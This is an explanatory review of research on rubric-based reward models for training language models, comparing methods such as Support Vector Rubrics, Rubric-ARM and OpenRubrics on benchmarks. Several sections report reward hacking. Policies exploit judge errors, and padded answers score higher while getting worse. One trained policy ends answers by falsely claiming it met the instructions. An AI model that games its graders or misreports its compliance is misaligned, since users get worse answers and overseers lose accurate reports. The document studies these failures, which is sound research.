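Rubricon did better than RRD in a test by Tkachenko and colleagues. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts with each method's rubrics, then scored answers to 500 other prompts on the physicians' rubrics. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite judged both the training and the test, so they had two other models grade the same final answers:

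| Test judge | RRD | Rubricon | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70.8% | 73.9% | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.8% | 67.5% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6% | 57.1% | 3.5 |

Rubricon's lead holds with all three judges, so it probably doesn't come from overfitting to the judge used in training. Its gain over the original model is less certain because the other two judges graded only the two trained models. The training judge scored Rubricon 20.5% higher than the original model, a gain of about 13 points. Tkachenko and colleagues also trained on the physicians' rubrics while choosing their settings, but they didn't publish that score, which would have provided the missing comparison with human-written rubrics.

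### Why a useful reward need not match an expert rubric

Rubricon's rankings of HealthBench answers correlated at only 0.39 with the physicians', yet training on its rubrics raised scores on theirs. One reason is that a training reward only has to separate the policy's own responses. Rezaei and colleagues prove a limit on the harm from omissions:

error in the training update ≤ G × total weight of the missing criteria

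Here G measures how strongly the policy's output probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. A step in the proof gives a tighter limit by replacing the total weight with the standard deviation of the points the missing criteria would have awarded. Leaving out a criterion that nearly every response meets therefore does little harm. The proof assumes that the criteria already in the rubric are correct, so it doesn't apply to a rubric with a criterion that rewards a guessed interest rate.

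Training can also teach habits that carry over to other prompts. The policies that Shen and colleagues trained on general chat improved on medical conversations. Qwen3-4B's completeness score rose by 12.5 points and its accuracy score by 5.5. The policy can't have learned the physicians' criteria for those conversations, so it must have learned something more general. Training with a rubric that misses half of what an expert would list for one prompt may still make a model more thorough across thousands of prompts.

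### Satisfying the judge without improving

A policy can also raise its reward by learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on generated rubrics from the RubricHub collection. Either GPT-4o-mini or the more reliable GPT-OSS-120B supplied the reward. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same responses against the same criteria.

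They took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the response never made, or gave credit for being on the right topic.

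The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini reached its best HealthBench score at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for both training and testing. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends grading the policy's responses every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It also recommends tracking the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met, although the two judges can still make the same mistakes.

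### Satisfying the rubric without improving

Better judging doesn't help if the rubric omits something important. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers changed as follows:

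| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

These judges are also models, and each setup had only one training run. But model judges usually err in favor of long answers, and training had made the answers much longer, so surface bias is unlikely to explain why the judges preferred the original model.

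The rubrics mostly rewarded adding things. Criteria for including a fact, disclaimer or formatting carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. This is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the weights would fix the problem.

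Adding up points makes a rubric easier to game. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. For example, a walking tour that loses a point for running to four hours could win it back by listing opening hours. One alternative is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the response meets all of them.

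### Are generated rubrics easier to game?

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that rubrics generated directly from a prompt are vulnerable because they omit criteria or leave them vague. In one example, the rubric checks only that the response names Paris as the capital of France, so a response that also places the city in Asia gets full marks. Before training, the method has a model look for flawed responses that would still score well and revise the rubric to catch them. Policies trained on the revised rubrics scored best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other generation methods. However, a person could easily have written the same rubric, since few people would think to check the continent.

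HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are similarly imbalanced, but less so. Criteria that reward including something carry 76.1% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carry 22.5%, nearly three times the share in RubricHub. The larger share for these checks might make the rubrics harder to game, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on them. The AlpacaEval results from Rezaei and colleagues suggest that human-written rubrics offer limited protection against gaming, since training on them raised the ordinary win rate by 16.4 points but slightly lowered the length-controlled win rate.

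This also weakens the evidence from HealthBench scores. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose until the end of training, but judges without a rubric preferred the original model on HealthBench prompts too. The gains the other groups report on physicians' rubrics could therefore partly reflect longer answers that cover more points. A fairer test would train one policy on each kind of rubric and have physicians compare both with the original model, without using a rubric.

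## Methods that try to close the gap

Sun and colleagues argue that models write weak rubrics because they usually describe a good response, with criteria such as clarity and completeness. Two competing responses often both meet these, so the criteria may be sound but don't help a judge choose between the two. Several groups have tried to get criteria that separate responses by learning from pairs of responses in which people have already picked the better one.

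### Describing and discriminating

In the walking-tour example, "Is the plan clear?" describes a good response, and both plans pass. "Is the route accessible to people who walk with difficulty?" discriminates, because only the plain plan passes. One measure of the difference is a criterion's edge:

edge = share of better responses that pass − share of worse responses that pass

If 95% of the better responses and 95% of the worse ones pass a criterion, its edge is 0. If 60% of the better responses and 20% of the worse ones pass, its edge is 0.4. A negative edge means that the worse responses pass more often.

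Tkachenko and colleagues' Rubricon uses this measure without human preferences. It assumes that responses from a strong model, GPT-5.1, are better than those from a weak one, a small Llama model. Rubricon keeps the draft rubric with the highest average edge and later drops criteria whose edge is below −0.10. Its accuracy on RubricBench was still only 59.8%, so criteria that separate the two models' responses don't necessarily separate responses of similar quality.

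### Learning from preferred and rejected responses

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show a model a prompt and two responses, tell it which one people preferred, and ask for criteria that explain the choice. They keep a rubric only if the same model picks the preferred response when judging with it. They then train a small model to write such rubrics from the prompt alone and another to judge with them. The pair, Rubric-RM-8B, averaged 70.1% across a set of preference benchmarks, compared with 61.7% for the best other reward model of similar size and 57.7% for the base model without this training, which wrote and applied its own rubrics.

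In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that rubrics of this kind contain many redundant criteria. When they deleted a few criteria at random from each training rubric and retrained the judge, accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points. In their method, a model analyzes each response separately, quotes the passages that support its assessment, and then condenses the differences into a short rubric. They trained the rubric writer on only 3,000 examples. With its rubrics, an untrained Qwen3-8B judge averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 79.0% with rubrics written in one step and 76.4% with no rubrics.

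However, CDRRM's rubric writer reads both responses as well as the prompt. In one example, a user wants an executive summary of a company's website, and the first rule is that the summary must not break off mid-sentence, as the longer response does. Someone who had seen only the prompt would be unlikely to think of this rule, so these results provide little evidence about rubrics written from the prompt alone.

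*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, which trains the rubric writer and the judge in turn. It holds one model fixed and rewards the other whenever the judge picks the preferred response. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8%, compared with 70.1% for Rubric-RM. Training the rubric writer first gave only 72.4%, perhaps because a weak judge gives it unreliable feedback. In one test, a user asked whether a thumb war is violent. An older judge preferred a response about armed conflict, while Rubric-ARM's first rule required the response to address thumb wars.

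Much of that improvement may come from the judge. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested the two methods' rubrics with the same untrained judge, Qwen3-8B, as well as with each method's own judge:

| Rubrics from | RewardBench 2, same judge | RewardBench 2, own judge | RewardBench, same judge | RewardBench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM-8B | 51.3 | 54.4 | 75.1 | 76.9 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 51.6 | 60.8 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

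Rubric-ARM's rubrics were better on RewardBench but made almost no difference on RewardBench 2. The smaller Rubric-RM-4B judge scored higher on RewardBench 2 without a rubric (56.5%) than with rubrics from its own method (51.3%).

### How Support Vector Rubrics works

Sun and colleagues' method, published in June 2026, builds one bank of criteria and learns which of them to use for which prompts, instead of writing a new rubric for each prompt. It is named after support vector machines, classifiers whose dividing line depends only on the examples closest to it.

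The criteria come from HelpSteer3's human comparisons. Given a prompt, two responses and which one people preferred, GPT-OSS-120B proposes two to six criteria that the preferred response meets better. Removing near-duplicates left a bank of 1,024 criteria, averaging 15 words each.

A small network, the selector, then divides a total weight of 1 among the criteria, giving most of them exactly zero. Its only input is the words and two-word phrases in the prompt, so neither response can influence the weights. Sun and colleagues argue that a simple selector is enough because keywords like "python" usually indicate the type of prompt. Each criterion also has a learned importance that is the same for every prompt.

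The judge checks both responses against each selected criterion, and a formula combines the results into a margin:

F(x, A, B) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) × wᵢ × zᵢ(A, B)

Here x is the prompt, αᵢ(x) is the selector's weight for criterion i, and wᵢ is the criterion's importance. The judge's result, zᵢ, starts at 1 if only response A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 if both pass or both fail. It then increases by 0.25 if the judge considers A better on that criterion, or decreases by 0.25 if the judge considers B better. A wins if F is positive.

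Suppose A is the plain walking-tour plan and B the elegant one with the tower climb. The numbers below are invented:

| Criterion | α | w | z | α × w × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the people it is for | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Gives the number of items requested | 0.3 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.075 |
| Has a warm, engaging tone | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.25 | −0.125 |

The margin is 1.05, so the plain plan wins. If every criterion counted equally, the z values would sum to −0.25 and the elegant plan would win.

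Training adjusts the selector and the importance weights to reduce log(1 + e^(−F)), where F is the margin in favor of the response that people preferred. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the margin in place of the difference between two scores. In the example, the loss is 0.30 if people preferred the plain plan and 1.35 if they preferred the elegant one. A further penalty discourages the selector from choosing criteria with similar wording.

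Training runs for three rounds. After each of the first two, the method collects the pairs that the current criteria get wrong or barely right, defined as a margin of 0.2 or less. For each pair, GPT-OSS-120B writes a hard negative, a response that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one in some important way. The method keeps whichever inferior response has the smallest margin, uses these difficult pairs to propose new criteria, and removes criteria that contribute little. The number of criteria in active use rose from 19 to 52 to 86, but most of the bank remained unused.

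For a new prompt, the method uses six criteria. If the selector has given weight to fewer than six, the method fills the remaining places with dissimilar criteria from the bank, each with a weight of 1. Judging each pair takes one call, compared with two when the judge writes its own rubric first.

### Results on RubricBench

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the learned criteria reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for human-written rubrics and 59.0% for the judge's own:

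| Domain | Learned criteria | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 81.8 | 80.6 |
| Instruction following | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| STEM reasoning | 82.4 | 83.6 |
| Coding | 83.4 | 86.4 |
| Safety | 83.8 | 92.5 |
| All | 82.8 | 83.1 |

The overall difference is three pairs out of 1,147, well within the sampling error of about three percentage points either way. The safety deficit is only about seven pairs, but the judge also did worse on safety in two other benchmarks when it used the learned criteria instead of no rubric. Its safety score fell from 91.4% to 82.8% on RewardBench and from 83.3% to 72.4% on RewardBench 2. Only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concern safety, because HelpSteer3 contains few examples of refusals.

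The bank also works with judges that were not used in training, four of which scored between 77.4% and 82.4% with it. GPT-4o-mini scored 80.3%, well above the 73.4% that Zhou and colleagues measured for the same model with human-written rubrics.

Part of that difference may come from how each method turns verdicts into a decision. The learned method uses the formula, while a judge with a human-written rubric picks the winner itself. In one coding pair, the judge rated the two responses equal on six human-written criteria and A slightly better on the seventh, but chose B. Using a formula might raise the human rubrics' score too, in which case the 0.3-point difference understates their advantage.

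No independent replication seems to have appeared. Tkachenko and colleagues and Liu and Wang both published RubricBench results in October 2026, but neither tested Support Vector Rubrics. Liu and Wang's own method, ReVeR, writes rubrics from the prompt alone and lets the judge run short programs to check things like word counts. They report results for two of the five domains:

| Method | General chat | Instruction following |
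|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM-8B | 47.7 | 53.7 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 49.6 | 50.4 |
| ReVeR, before reinforcement learning | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| ReVeR, after reinforcement learning | 52.3 | 62.1 |

These scores are 20 to 35 points below those of Support Vector Rubrics. Model size probably isn't the main reason, although the judges here are much smaller than GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the larger model that supplied ReVeR's training examples, scored only 53.9% and 66.7% using the same procedure. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 80.2% overall with the learned criteria.

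### Where learned and human criteria disagree

The two sets of criteria have almost equal scores but lead to different verdicts on 307 pairs, or 26.8% of the benchmark. The learned criteria are right on 152 of these and the human-written rubrics on 155. Both are wrong on 42 pairs, not many more than the 33 expected if their errors were unrelated.

The learned criteria do better when people wanted a restrained reply. For the polite email described earlier, the selected criteria favored sticking to the requested content, so the judge chose the short reply. The learned criteria also have a small lead on pairs labeled only by human preference, with seven more correct than the human-written rubrics.

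The human-written rubrics do better when what matters most is whether a response did the task at all. In one example, a user asks for a polished version of a self-introduction for graduate school. Response A lists suggestions in neat bullet points, and Response B supplies the revised text. A judge using the learned criteria picks A because they reward structure and coherence, while a judge using the human-written rubric picks B because it requires a revised introduction. The learned criteria can also favor code that looks tidy but doesn't work.

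In another case, a user pastes 29 numbers without saying what they are. The learned criteria favor a response that confidently calculates something from them, while the human-written rubric favors one that asks for clarification. As in the savings question with no interest rate, the prompt is missing information. A keyword-based selector cannot detect this, and Sun and colleagues found no criterion in the bank for such cases.

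### Which parts of the method matter

Sun and colleagues removed or changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 82.8 |
| One criterion instead of six | 81.5 |
| No penalty for similar criteria | 81.1 |
| Each response scored separately | 79.7 |
| No hard negatives | 79.0 |
| No focus on difficult pairs | 77.6 |
| Criteria written to describe good responses | 73.5 |
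| Equal weights for the six criteria | 64.3 |

Replacing the discriminating criteria with descriptive ones lowers the score by 9.3 points, which supports the diagnosis. But the descriptive version still scores 14.5 points higher than the judge's own rubrics, while discriminating criteria with equal weights score only 5.3 points higher. Learning how much weight to give each criterion therefore seems to matter more than how the model generates the criteria.

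The result for a single criterion supports the same conclusion. One criterion, chosen without reference to the responses, gives 81.5% accuracy, while six with equal weights give 64.3%. If each criterion counted as one independent vote, accuracy would fall that far only if the other five were right about 53% of the time. This estimate is rough because the judge's verdicts on different criteria are probably related, but it suggests that most of the six add very little. In the full method, the learned weights must keep the other criteria from outvoting the best one.

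Sun and colleagues suggest that a single point often decides close pairs, and that the top criterion isolates it. A human-written rubric for a science question would state that point, but the bank rarely contains it. Of the 45,693 selections that Sun and colleagues count, the selector chose science criteria 2 times and coding criteria 32 times. (Six criteria for each of RubricBench's prompts would make only 6,882 selections, so the count must cover more than one run.) Science and coding make up nearly half of RubricBench, yet the judge decided those pairs almost entirely with criteria about general quality, instruction following, safety and conversation.

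A general criterion can still help, because one that demands accuracy might make the judge check a calculation it would otherwise skim. But the selector can't supply the right answer, and some of the bank's most heavily weighted science criteria apply to only one training question. One is whether the response gives the probability of hitting exactly two shots as 6p²(1 − p)².

### Has the method learned to write good rubrics?

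Sun and colleagues conclude that the rubric gap comes largely from how models obtain their criteria. In their view, models have the necessary ability, and preference data gives them the right objective. The result does show that a judge can do about as well on these pairs without a human-written rubric for each prompt.

This method drew on more than 36,000 human comparisons before it received any test prompts, while RubricBench's annotators worked from the instruction alone. It also chooses existing criteria instead of working out what a particular request needs. Its results therefore don't show that a model can read a prompt and write a rubric as well as a person can.

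Another possible explanation is that the weights learned patterns common in pairs like RubricBench's. Zhou and colleagues kept many pairs because the rejected response was much longer, better formatted or more confident. The method's training also concentrates on pairs that its current criteria get wrong or barely right, so it may have included similar pairs. A criterion such as "avoids unrequested expansion" would then pick the right response in many pairs without measuring the prompt's specific requirements.

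The results on general benchmarks fit this explanation. On RubricBench, the learned criteria removed 62% of the errors that GPT-OSS-120B made without a rubric. On RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, they removed less than 2%, raising average accuracy from 87.0% to 87.2%. Sun and colleagues attribute the small gain to the judge already doing well on those benchmarks. But the judge still gets 13% of the pairs wrong there, and the learned criteria helped in only six of the twelve categories. Accuracy rose most in precise instruction following, from 67.5% to 81.9%, but losses elsewhere, mainly in safety, canceled most of that gain.

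Results on RM-Bench count against the simplest version, in which the criteria just favor short, plain answers. The better response has the richer style in the benchmark's easy pairs and the plainer style in its hard pairs, so a preference for plain answers should help on the hard pairs and hurt on the easy ones. The learned criteria helped on both, by 2.1 and 2.3 points. A subtler version could still be true, because the selector can favor plain answers for only some types of prompts.

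Familiarity with HelpSteer3 could also have helped the learned criteria, because removing overlapping text doesn't remove the influence of its annotators' preferences, which also shaped some of RubricBench's labels. Weak evidence suggests this wasn't decisive. Three categories in Sun and colleagues' analysis (general, code and STEM) have the same names as parts of HelpSteer3, so their pairs may come from it. On those pairs, the learned criteria did slightly worse than the human-written rubrics, with a net deficit of seven pairs.

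Other attempts to train rubric generators to tell responses apart have also produced more general criteria. In Liu and Wang's reinforcement learning, the generator gets no reward when the two responses tie. On instruction-following prompts, the share of pass-or-fail rules fell from 66.1% to 52.5% as the generator shifted to graded qualities, which break ties more easily. Criteria such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. The F1 score against the human-written rubrics fell from 46.3 to 38.1, but preference accuracy hardly changed. In the ranking tests by Chen, Li and colleagues, RubricARROW-8B, another generator trained on preferences, had a correlation of 0.22 with expert rubrics, about half of GPT-5.2's.

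High preference accuracy doesn't guarantee a good training reward either. Liu and Wang trained a policy with Rubric-ARM, the most accurate of the earlier rubric-based judges they tested. The policy's score on Arena-Hard rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but its accuracy on IFEval, where programs check whether responses follow instructions, fell from 77.0% to 73.8%. The policy had learned to end responses by claiming to have met the requirements, which it did in 56 of its 541 IFEval responses, compared with one for the original model. Sun and colleagues haven't trained a policy with their criteria, so nobody knows whether they would encourage similar behavior.

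Changing the surface features of RubricBench's pairs would help decide between the two explanations. RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks used in *Rubrics on Trial*, combines subtle differences in content with controlled variations in style. Researchers could similarly rewrite RubricBench's responses so that the better response is longer and more polished in half of the pairs, and have people confirm that it is still better. They would then run the same judge with the existing bank and with the human-written rubrics, combining the verdicts by the same formula. If the learned criteria identify what matters in a response, the bank and the human-written rubrics should remain about equally accurate. If the weights depend on the worse response being showier, accuracy should fall much further with the bank than with the human-written rubrics.

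Researchers could run an easier check, without collecting new responses, by giving each prompt the criteria that the selector chose for a random other prompt in the same domain. Human-written rubrics would be nearly useless after such a swap. If the learned criteria still scored close to 80%, they could hardly be working as prompt-specific rubrics.
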